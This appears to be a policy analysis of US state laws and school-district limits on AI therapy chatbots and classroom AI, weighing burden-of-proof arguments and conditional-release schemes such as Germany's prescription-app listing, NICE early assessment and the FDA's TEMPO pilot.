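| State | What the law bars | Main exemptions | Who is liable | Would evidence lift the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy by AI, and advertising it | Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, peer support, religious counselling | Companies and individuals, up to $10,000 per violation | No |
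| Nevada | AI "specifically programmed" to give professional mental health care, and claims that any AI can give it | Self-help products that don't claim to be professional care, administrative tools | AI providers, up to $15,000 per violation | No, apart from a possible opening for school staff |
| Vermont | Mental health services from a company without a professional | Approved research, and AI whose work a professional reviews | Companies, which the state or private parties can sue | Indirectly, through the FDA |
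| Utah | Selling users' data, hiding that the chatbot is AI, some advertising | Chatbots that give only scripted output | Suppliers, up to $2,500 per violation | There is no ban to lift, but testing helps a company defend itself |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. Therapists can use AI for billing and notes, but they can't let it talk to clients as a therapist would or "detect emotions or mental states". In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025) ask whether the ban on detecting mental states covers software that listens to a session, with the patient's consent, and alerts the therapist to a risk of suicide. The law doesn't make this clear, so a rule meant to protect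 patients could keep a safety tool from them.

Nevada's governor signed the state's law on 5 June 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The words "specifically programmed" in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) cover a purpose-built therapy chatbot but probably not ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT gives the same answers. OpenAI still can't tell people in Nevada that ChatGPT is a therapist, because the bill's rule on claims applies to every AI provider.

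The Nevada law addresses evidence only once. It bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, but lets those staff use AI themselves under a state policy. That policy must include a way to examine the AI's "accuracy and efficacy", though the law doesn't specify how effective the AI has to be.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as H.816, took effect when the governor signed it on 17 June 2026. It comes closest to drug approval because a company can test a therapy chatbot in a study approved by an ethics board, submit the results to the FDA and, if the FDA authorises the product, offer it to patients whose mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. The FDA has not yet authorised a therapy chatbot, so no company can yet offer one this way.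 The law also requires the professional to review and approve "any mental health services" the AI provides. It's unclear whether a professional who recommends an authorised chatbot would have to read its conversations, a requirement that would remove much of the reason for using one.

The Vermont law may also have a gap. It defines mental health services as those that involve both therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions, and it defines a therapeutic decision as a "final clinical determination" about diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a chatbot that only listens and comforts could argue that the law doesn't cover its product, which makes no such determinations.

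### Utah's defence for companies that test

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) lets companies sell mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that the chatbot is AI. The law covers any generative chatbot that talks much as a therapist would and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. So a company can't avoid the law just by leaving out the word "therapy".

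If the state accuses a company of breaking its rules on professional conduct, for instance by practising without a licence, the company has a defence if it can show that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state, followed it and kept records of how it developed the chatbot. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the company tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards. Those tests should ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

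Unlike the Illinois law, this gives companies a reason to test. The company has the records, so it bears the burden of proof, but only after someone has accused it. The defence doesn't cover lawsuits by injured users.

Utah's comparison with a human therapist is a hard standard to meet if a court takes it literally. If therapy seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 users with no serious harm to be 95% confident that its chatbot is no worse. Few trials are that large. But the company has to file only its procedures, not its results, and a court might accept a much smaller test. The policy must also provide for reviews of "efficacy", but the law sets no minimum, so a harmless chatbot that helps nobody could qualify.

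### The limits in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year pause on the use of generative AI by students from preschool through eighth grade. The pause affects nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Students with disabilities can keep their assistive technology, and teachers can still plan lessons with AI. Up to 50,000 high school students can use one of five approved products for short periods under a teacher's supervision.

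Mayor Zohran Mamdani put the burden of proof on the sellers. He said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, other than research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research on AI in learning as mixed. Some personalised tutors have produced gains, but students who write essays with AI show signs of weaker critical thinking. Michael Mulgrew, head of the city's teachers' union, also wanted schools to avoid new products until someone has vetted them (Taitt, *No AI until high school*).

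Other reasons the city gave have little to do with evidence. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that no app can replicate the "productive struggle" through which children learn. A trial could prove him wrong if he means that students who use AI learn less, but not if he thinks that children should work through hard problems with other people regardless of their test scores.

Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the pause depending on results and feedback from principals, teachers and students. A group of parents, educators, students and experts will make recommendations in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The city hasn't said what results would be good enough. The pause will end after a year unless the city extends it.

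The city will also learn little from the pilots about the children it is protecting. All five are in high schools, and Mamdani stressed that none of the products is a chatbot, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about AI tutors for ten-year-olds. One of the maths products, Edia, is limited to 20 minutes a week, or 12 hours over a 36-week school year, so if students don't improve, its maker can reasonably say they hardly used it.

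The city could still get good evidence about older students. If more classes apply than it can accept, it could choose among them by lot and compare the classes that got in with those that didn't. A pilot with 10,000 students and an equally large comparison group could detect an effect size of about 0.1, even after accounting for classmates tending to get similar scores. So far the city has promised a "limited evaluation plan". It chose the products for privacy, safety and the way they teach, and its standard software review doesn't yet cover whether students learn. New York is therefore less strict about evidence for its own pilots than Mamdani was about the products he paused.

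A before-and-after comparison would also be difficult. City officials have admitted that they have little data on how much AI schools were already using, according to *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (Elsen-Rooney and Zimmerman, 2026).

Los Angeles acted within hours of New York, and its ban covered students of every age. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets, which surprised the school board. According to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), both cities were responding to parents' concerns about technology in schools. Klein adds that such bans are technically very difficult because so many products now include AI.

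Los Angeles officials have been vaguer than New York's about how their limits might end. They described a moratorium for the current school year but told board members it would last until further notice, according to Education Week. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive, an education news site, that the limits apply while the district reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. A committee will recommend a policy by the end of the school year. It could recommend lifting the limits because the safeguards look good, even if no one has shown that students learn more with AI.

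Both districts have imposed similar restrictions before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so the next month, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. No one could have measured by then what a year with ChatGPT did for students' learning, so opinion must have changed for other reasons.

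Some campaigners want much longer bans. In September, candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to demand a three-year ban, Axios reported. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, calls for five years nationwide in *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026). A longer ban would give researchers time for proper trials, but they would still need somewhere to run them.

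### Bills that would extend or loosen the bans

State legislators have shown more interest in who supervises mental health AI than in whether it works. Worst Pills, Best Pills cites a review of 793 state AI bills introduced between January 2022 and May 2025, of which 143 were relevant to mental health. Of those, 84 dealt with fraud, manipulation or deception and 49 required human involvement. The article mentions no bill that would make sellers prove a benefit. According to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), California's new child-safety laws penalise technology companies for harm to children, which is different from requiring proof that a product helps.

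Pennsylvania's House Bill 1993 closely resembles the Illinois law, according to a January briefing by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses that state's therapists. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the 2025–26 session ends. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and, as introduced, makes no exception for chatbots shown to help them. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

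House Bill 5003 in the Illinois General Assembly would loosen the state's ban by exempting clinical research at academic medical centres until 2030. The current legislature's term ends in January 2027, so this bill also has little time left to pass. It would let researchers study AI only as an addition to care from a licensed professional. They still couldn't test a chatbot on people who have no therapist, although those people have the most to gain from one.

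### Where people go instead

The most practical objection to these bans is that people may turn to something worse. Szoke and colleagues point out that people already use general-purpose chatbots, which have little clinical evidence behind them, for support. If a ban removes an app that clinicians helped design, some of its users will probably use ChatGPT instead.

Whether that makes the ban a mistake depends on how many people switch and how dangerous each product is. Suppose the banned app seriously harms one user in 1,000, and a general-purpose chatbot harms three in 1,000. If everyone switches, the ban triples the harm. If a fifth switch and the rest stop using chatbots, it cuts the harm by 40%. In this example, the ban reduces harm only if fewer than a third of users switch. (This leaves out any good the app was doing, as well as what happens to people who give up on chatbots altogether.)

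Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Supporters of the bans can also question whether purpose-built apps are safer, since many of their makers haven't shown that they are. And a person who confides in ChatGPT may be less likely to mistake it for treatment than someone using one of those apps, and so more likely to keep looking for a therapist. This is plausible, but it is a guess about users, and the bans don't require anyone to check it.

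### Whether a ban discourages trials

A company has less reason to pay for a trial if it can't sell the product even when the trial succeeds. So far this effect is probably small. Illinois and Nevada together have about 16 million people, less than 5% of the US population, and a company with good results could sell in most other states. If thirty states copied Illinois, the incentive would be much weaker. The Illinois law could also affect universities, because it doesn't exempt research. Szoke and colleagues warn that this may stop researchers from studying whether such tools are safe and effective.

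One proposal is a standard that a tool could meet. It would require at least two randomised trials, or strong studies of individual patients, showing that the tool works at least as well as an established treatment without harming people. Experts would also check samples of its conversations, at least 80% of which would have to do what the tool is supposed to do. The standard is based on criteria that psychologists adopted for talking therapies in the 1990s, after which the number of trials grew quickly. The criteria gave researchers a clear target, though other things may have contributed to the growth.

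*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that the state could deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. Supporters can reply that legislators can change the law if such a treatment appears, and that people can also be harmed while the state waits for proof of harm. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator and former maths teacher, said at Mamdani's press conference that the state had more than a decade of research on phones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and he was glad not to wait that long again.

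Some supporters also have an interest in the outcome. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes an official statement that lists protecting mental health workers' jobs among the law's aims. Social workers led the campaign in Nevada, according to their own association's account, NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, which stresses that AI platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials or oversight. The concern about accountability is reasonable whoever raises it. But the aim of protecting therapists' jobs gives lawmakers a reason to keep out chatbots that work, perhaps a stronger reason than it gives them to keep out chatbots that don't.

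Legislators can keep a licensed person in charge and still allow a use once evidence supports it, as Vermont has done. Its law counts physicians as mental health professionals, so if the FDA ever authorises a therapy chatbot, a patient who can't find a therapist could ask a family doctor to recommend it.

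## The case for making critics prove harm first

A ban on therapy chatbots keeps them from the people they would have helped as well as from those they would have harmed. Some opponents of these bans would shift the burden of proof to critics, letting a new product stay on sale until someone proves that it does serious harm.

The best-known supporter of this view is Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He calls it permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be able to try new technologies without asking a regulator first. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) puts the burden of proof on those who favour precaution, and wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before governments restrict anything. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) applies the same rule to AI, treating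 it as innocent until proven guilty. If problems appear, governments and users can deal with them through product recalls, consumer protection law and the courts.

### Why free sale might be the right default

Part of the argument is about freedom. An adult who wants to talk to a chatbot about a divorce is making a decision about their own life, and it isn't obvious why they should need a regulator's approval. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) quotes the economist Peter Temin, who wanted to give people more choice over medicines "whether or not people are capable of understanding the relevant information". Most people wouldn't go that far. The argument is much weaker for children and hardly applies to a student whose teacher has assigned the software.

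A second argument is about consistency, since most sellers who promise to improve people's lives never have to prove that they do. Nobody makes a publisher test a self-help book or a private tutor run a trial. If a workbook of exercises for anxiety can go on sale untested, it seems odd to demand a trial of a chatbot that teaches the same exercises. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* points out a similar oddity in the Illinois ban, which lets a life coach with no mental health licence guide a client through a chatbot session but forbids a licensed psychologist from doing so.

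An editor can read every page of a workbook before it goes on sale, whereas nobody can read in advance everything a chatbot will tell a suicidal user. This is a good reason to test chatbots for safety, but a weaker reason to demand more proof of benefit from them than from workbooks.

Thierer's third argument is that restricting a technology can deprive people of benefits they never learn about. He borrows it from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, who complained that people judge policies by the effects they can see and ignore the rest. Thierer's example is the internet, which businesses could not use commercially until 1989. Nobody campaigned for online shops in 1985, because nobody knew what they were missing. The example favors his case somewhat, since he chose a technology that turned out well. A fair assessment would also include restrictions on technologies that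 would have failed.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer does accept some precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm has to meet all five conditions, a chatbot would probably not qualify, because a user's suicide is irreversible and catastrophic but very unlikely for any one user. In an earlier interview with Jared Meyer, though, Thierer said there might be a compelling case for restricting a new drug, for example. So even he may have to decide how closely a therapy chatbot resembles a drug.

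### People with nobody else to ask

More than a billion people have a mental health condition, according to *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, a release from PAHO, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas. Health Policy Watch reports from the same WHO data that fewer than 10% of people with a condition receive care in low-income countries, compared with more than 50% in richer ones. Low-income countries have barely more than one mental health worker per 100,000 people, while high-income countries have more than 60, according to WHO's *World mental health today*. If the worldwide rate of illness applies, a city of a million people in a low-income country has about 120,000 people with a mental health condition and about 11 workers to treat them, or more than 10,000 people per worker.

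Rich countries have gaps in mental health care too. *Why We Should Let AI Compete in Mental Health Care*, an article from the American advocacy group Free the People, says that one in four American adults with a mental illness reports an unmet need for treatment.

The earlier calculation changes for people who have no access to a therapist. Suppose a useless chatbot harms someone who would otherwise see a therapist as much as a working one would help them. Allowing the chatbot then makes sense only if it is at least 50% likely to work. For someone who has no therapy to delay, a useless chatbot may only waste some time. If that does a fifth as much harm, the threshold falls to about 17%.

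A chatbot gives people access to care only if it works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that purpose-built tools can reach "patients who might never seek help otherwise", and describes such treatments as "demonstrably effective". A company that has demonstrated that its chatbot works loses very little by having to show the evidence, so the argument about access only benefits companies that don't have the evidence yet.

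The argument also depends on where people live. The figures for low-income countries are a poor objection to a ban in Illinois, because the ban doesn't affect anyone in those countries. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post, reports that the median NHS talking therapy service in England starts treatment 21 days after referral. It also reports much worse shortages in children's services and in care for severe illness. An English adult with mild depression can wait for better evidence more easily than a teenager with no prospect of an appointment.

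Supporters add that people will use chatbots whatever regulators decide. Karin Andrea Stephan, who co-founded the chatbot company Earkick, told the Associated Press that millions of people use these tools and are "not going back", as Fortune reported. She has an obvious interest in this being true. But Mulligan similarly argues that when regulators delay a medical treatment, some patients turn to remedies no regulator has checked, and that an estimate of the harm from regulation should include the damage those remedies do.

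### New Mexico's reading test

In New Mexico, six-year-olds might lose out if AI reading software is delayed. In 2025 the state turned to Amira, which listens to young children read aloud and flags those who may need help. Many parents objected, partly because they didn't want a company to keep recordings of their children's voices. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the software, and districts across the state can now opt out.

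*Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October 2026 essay by Casap, argues that this resistance will harm children. Casap spent 15 years as a Google executive promoting technology in classrooms. He cites state figures showing that Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates, while the previous computer-based test had flagged 45%, often because a child's first language wasn't English.

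These figures show why it matters what a school would use instead. Bellwether, an American education nonprofit, wants regulators who remove a product to say what will replace it. If New Mexico went back to its previous test, schools would flag about 450 of every 1,000 first graders instead of 167. Specialists would then have to spend time on nearly 300 more children, most of whom probably don't have dyslexia.

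The figures don't quite support Casap's conclusion that "the technology is working", because Amira could flag the right number of children and still flag the wrong ones. Suppose 167 children in 1,000 have dyslexia and a test picks 167 at random. It would match the national rate, yet find only about 28 of the 167 children with dyslexia. To find out how accurate Amira is, specialists would have to assess a sample of the children it flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

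Casap also compares resistance to Amira with refusal of measles vaccines. The comparison doesn't help him much, because researchers had tested the measles vaccine in trials before it went on sale. He writes that most educational technology has not earned people's trust, and he wants sceptics to sort the products with evidence from those without it. So he isn't really asking for free release, and his view is closer to that of people who want schools to demand proof than to Thierer's.

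### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best evidence on the harm caused by delay comes from the law that made American drug makers prove their drugs worked. In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated that the law had cut the number of drugs with new active ingredients from 41 a year to 16. The American number also fell by 54% relative to Britain's.

Peltzman used sales figures to test whether the missing drugs were the useless ones, in which case their absence would be good news. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have bought less of a new drug as they learnt how poor it was. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs.

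*The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, gives Peltzman's totals. The law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions and wanted Congress to repeal the law.

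The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that doctors learn which drugs work. Seidman points out that a doctor generally can't learn much from experience without a large controlled experiment, since patients often recover anyway. If so, a useless drug could keep selling for years. The claim that there was so little waste is also hard to reconcile with the Drug Efficacy Study, after which the FDA judged about a third of the older drugs ineffective. Chatbots raise the same problem, because people who keep using one may be getting better for other reasons.

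The FDA defended the law at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important new drugs had barely changed in 22 years. They also refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he later replied that "important" was a matter of opinion and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

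Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who wasn't a pharmacologist, refused. The question was partly unfair, because a drug that no company developed doesn't have a name.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the specific drugs that reached patients in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter system. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements on the subject. But the delay also depended on who applied the law. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman's sources at the agency blamed one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. Wardell wanted to keep regulation but rely more on monitoring after release.

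Regulators also have a reason to be slow. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner of the period, said the agency couldn't find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. An official who approves a bad drug is probably more likely to have to defend the decision publicly than one who delays a good drug.

Mulligan's more recent example is the Covid vaccine. He estimates that a half-year delay cost the US about a trillion dollars, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. That estimate is for a vaccine that turned out to work, and regulators have to decide before they know whether a product works. The vaccine is also an extreme case. People would each lose far less from a year without a chatbot that slightly improves their mood, though the total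 loss could still be large if millions of them would have used it.

### A different threshold for each disease

Regulators could reduce the harm from delay without moving the burden of proof, by accepting weaker evidence where delay is most harmful. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how much weaker that evidence could be. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. The paper instead looks for the threshold for each disease that would do patients the least total harm.

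An earlier version of the work, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. The cost of approving a useless drug is the harm from its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient on a scale where 1 is death. The cost of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease it would have treated:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

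The analysis assumes that a new drug has an even chance of working. It also counts the harm from running the trial, because each extra participant delays a working drug for everyone else. It then finds the threshold and trial size that minimise the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
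| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. So the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. If half of all new drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, about 22% of those that passed at the looser threshold would not work. Dying patients with no other treatment might well accept that risk.

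But the company would still have to run and pass a trial of about 2,000 people. The calculation supports setting a different standard of proof for each disease, but it doesn't support letting companies sell drugs until critics prove them harmful.

It also seems to conflict with device law, which usually requires more proof for more serious conditions. The two differ on how much harm a useless treatment does. Montazerhodjat and Lo count its side effects but not what patients lose by giving up a treatment that works. People with pancreatic cancer have little effective treatment to give up, but people with severe depression may lose a lot if they can get therapy or medication, and much less if they can't. A regulator could therefore reasonably require less proof for a chatbot used by people who have no other care, if it could keep the chatbot from replacing care for everyone else.

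### Release or wait

How likely a product is to work matters as much as how serious the condition is. Regulators are becoming more willing to estimate that likelihood numerically. The FDA has had guidance since 2010 on Bayesian methods for device trials. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency now offers similar guidance for drugs.

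A hypothetical AI product brings its users 10 units of benefit a year if it works and does them 10 units of harm a year if it doesn't. It has a useful life of five years, and a one-year trial would settle whether it works. The probability that it works is p.

Let p be the probability that the product works. If the company releases it without a trial, users can expect 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 units a year, or 5(20p − 10) over five years. If everyone waits for the trial, users get nothing in the first year, then 10 units a year for four years if the product works, for an expected total of 40p. If the company releases the product during the trial and withdraws it if it fails, users can expect (20p − 10) + 40p.

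| Chance that the product works | Release without a trial | Wait for the trial | Release during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20 | 12 | 8 |
| 60% | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 44 |

Releasing without a trial is better than waiting only if p is above 0.83. Releasing during the trial is better than waiting if p is above 0.5, and better than releasing without a trial unless the product is certain to work. So the harm that delay would do to people is a good reason to release a promising product early, but rarely a good reason to skip the trial.

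Thierer might fairly object that he would leave a bad product on sale only until someone proves it is bad, not for all five years. Suppose critics need k years to prove it, and the company then withdraws the product. A working product brings users 50 units over its life and a failed one loses them 10k, so they can expect 50p − 10k(1 − p). Selling the product immediately therefore beats waiting when p is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 0.5 if critics need one year and 0.75 if they need three.

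The case for putting the burden on critics therefore depends heavily on how quickly they can meet it. The FTC settled with Lumosity more than six years after one of the posts cited in its complaint. The product in this example would have reached the end of its life by then. Critics may also have trouble getting evidence from the company. And if they have to prove harm, a product that merely doesn't work could stay on sale indefinitely. For example, a useless AI tutor takes up students' lesson time without injuring anyone.

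The calculations that favor early release also assume that someone will run the trial. Once a company is selling its product, it has less to gain from a good result and more to lose from a bad one. The trial also becomes harder, because people in the comparison group can use the product anyway. If 30% of them do, and it works equally well for everyone, an effect size of 0.4 shrinks to 0.28 and the trial needs about twice as many people.

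The calculations also assume that a product which fails will leave the market. The follow-up to the Drug Efficacy Study shows that removal can take many years. Schemes for selling a product during a trial have to deal with both problems.

Finally, they assume that withdrawing the product undoes the harm, or at least stops it from growing. Some harms, such as a suicide, can't be reversed, though a student can make up some of a wasted term of maths. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, but companies could then give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, according to Seidman, and ten babies were born with deformities that no later withdrawal could undo. If a failed product in the example did 40 units of harm in its first year instead of 10, releasing it during the trial would beat waiting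 only if p were above 0.8.

### Caution also has victims

Thierer presents permissionless innovation as the alternative to the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that governments should restrict an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. This is a strong version of the principle, and no chatbot could satisfy it. Even a trial that found no serious harm among thousands of users could not rule out rare harms.

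A weaker version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lets governments act on incomplete evidence without making developers prove anything. For example, a state could require chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line before anyone had proved that chatbots cause suicides. The strong version would keep chatbots off the market until their makers proved that no user would come to harm.

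Most of Thierer's arguments work well against the strong version. They are much less effective against the weak version, because a crisis-line message takes very little to add and deprives nobody of a chatbot that helps them. He already concedes part of the weak version by making an exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm, though he also requires the harm to be highly probable.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argued that every option carries some risk, including a ban, so a rule against taking risks would forbid the ban too. If a state bans a therapy chatbot until its maker proves that it will harm nobody, the same principle would require the state to prove that the ban harms nobody, including people who have no other help. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on the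 dangers that come to mind most easily.

His objection applies equally to making critics prove harm first. Unrestricted release also harms people, and many of them are as hard to identify as the people a ban leaves without help. A man with depression may put off therapy for a year because an app seems to be enough. A student may learn less from an AI tutor than she would have from her teacher. Neither is likely to complain, because neither knows what would have happened otherwise, so critics may never find the people whose harm they must prove.

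## The case for release on condition that proof follows

Under conditional release, a company can sell its product for a limited time before proving that it works, and has to stop if the proof doesn't arrive. The seller bears the burden of proof throughout, but the default changes from sale to no sale on a set date. Some schemes also pay the seller in the meantime, which can help a small company afford a trial.

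As the earlier comparison showed, releasing a promising product during its trial can be better than waiting, provided that someone runs the trial and the product leaves the market if it fails. A conditional scheme must ensure both.

### Germany's apps on prescription

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe health apps, with public health insurers paying for them. According to the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), an app's maker applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices to have it put on the official list. The institute has three months to check the app's data protection, ease of use and evidence of a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as help with sticking to a treatment. The app must already qualify as a medical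 device under European law, according to BIOPRO's summary of the rules, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026).

An app with good enough evidence goes straight onto the permanent list. If the maker of a lower-risk app doesn't have that evidence yet, it can submit a study plan and get a provisional listing for up to 12 months, which the regulator can extend to 24. Makers of higher-risk apps must prove the benefit before listing.

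Insurers pay for a provisional app from the first day. The maker sets the price for the first year, and these prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077, currently averaging €544. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month and averages €227 for three months' use. If the maker can't show a benefit in time, the regulator is supposed to remove the app. The maker then keeps the first year's money but must repay what it received from the 13th month onwards.

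| Status on 31 December 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later confirmed | 34 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Total ever listed | 74 |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a final decision, 34 (68%) passed, though the regulator narrowed the approved use of one in five of those. The pass rate has been falling. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* reported a rate of 74% for the 38 apps decided by early 2025, which implies that about half of the 12 decided since then passed. The regulator added six apps and removed seven in 2025, leaving 58 on the list, but MTRC, a consultancy, counted 61 on 23 February 2026.

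*DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the makers' association SVDGV, says that every permanently listed app was supported by a randomised trial. The association has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, the scheme has produced the kind of evidence that Slingshot could afford to gather for Ash but didn't. German makers had a strong reason to run proper trials because they would lose their insurance income without them.

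By the earlier formula, a 68% chance of working justifies allowing an app if a useless app does less than about twice as much harm as a working one does good. Some of the apps that failed to prove a benefit may still have had one, since a small or badly run study can miss it. The 68% figure is only a rough guide to AI chatbots, because most of the mental health apps on the German list are structured courses, which are easier to test.

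### What failure costs in Germany

sinCephalea, an app to prevent migraines, went onto the provisional list in October 2022 at a price of €690. Two years later the regulator removed it for lack of a proven benefit. The maker sued, and a court ordered the regulator to put the app back while the case continued. The maker then became insolvent in February 2025, and the app finally left the list in January 2026. The insurers had paid the full price for more than three years, and they may never recover over €10 million.

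Nine makers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. Insurers could lose more than €25 million that makers of removed apps owe them, on top of nearly €8 million in first-year payments that those makers can legally keep. Even if insurers recover none of the debt, the total is about 8% of the €400 million they have spent on all the apps. That seems a tolerable price for finding out which apps work, though the figure leaves out the time patients spent on apps that didn't help them.

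GKV-Spitzenverband disagrees and wants to abolish provisional listing, arguing that insurers' money should pay for proven benefits, not for developing an industry. BVMed, which represents device makers, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and asks whether unclear or very high requirements partly explain the record.

Insurers could be better protected without abolishing the scheme. They would have less to recover if makers received the negotiated price from the first day, as GKV-Spitzenverband also proposes. Makers could also be required to set aside the money they might owe. Patients need a different protection, because some makers already advertise provisional apps as having "clinically confirmed" effectiveness, and a patient may not realise that the trial is still running.

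### Early use in the NHS

England's version provides less funding. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, can recommend a promising technology for use while its maker gathers more evidence, a process it calls early value assessment. In 2023 it recommended three online programmes on these terms for adults with depression, to be used with support from a clinician: Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression.

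NICE lists the gaps in the evidence, and makers are responsible for filling them with data from the services that use their products. They then send the results to NICE, which decides whether to recommend routine use. NICE can withdraw its recommendation if a maker doesn't cooperate. But an early recommendation doesn't require local services to buy the product, so a maker may struggle to find enough patients.

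Deprexis was already on Germany's permanent list when NICE asked for more evidence about it. Germany wanted to know whether the program helps patients, while NICE also wanted to know how it would compare with what English services already offered, and at what cost.

### TEMPO and payment for results

The American TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer a digital device before the FDA has authorised it. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may agree not to enforce several requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, the maker collects data on the device's performance, reports to the FDA at intervals such as every six months, and is expected to apply for authorisation later. Patients must use the device alongside clinician-supervised care, and it can't pose a potential for serious risk.

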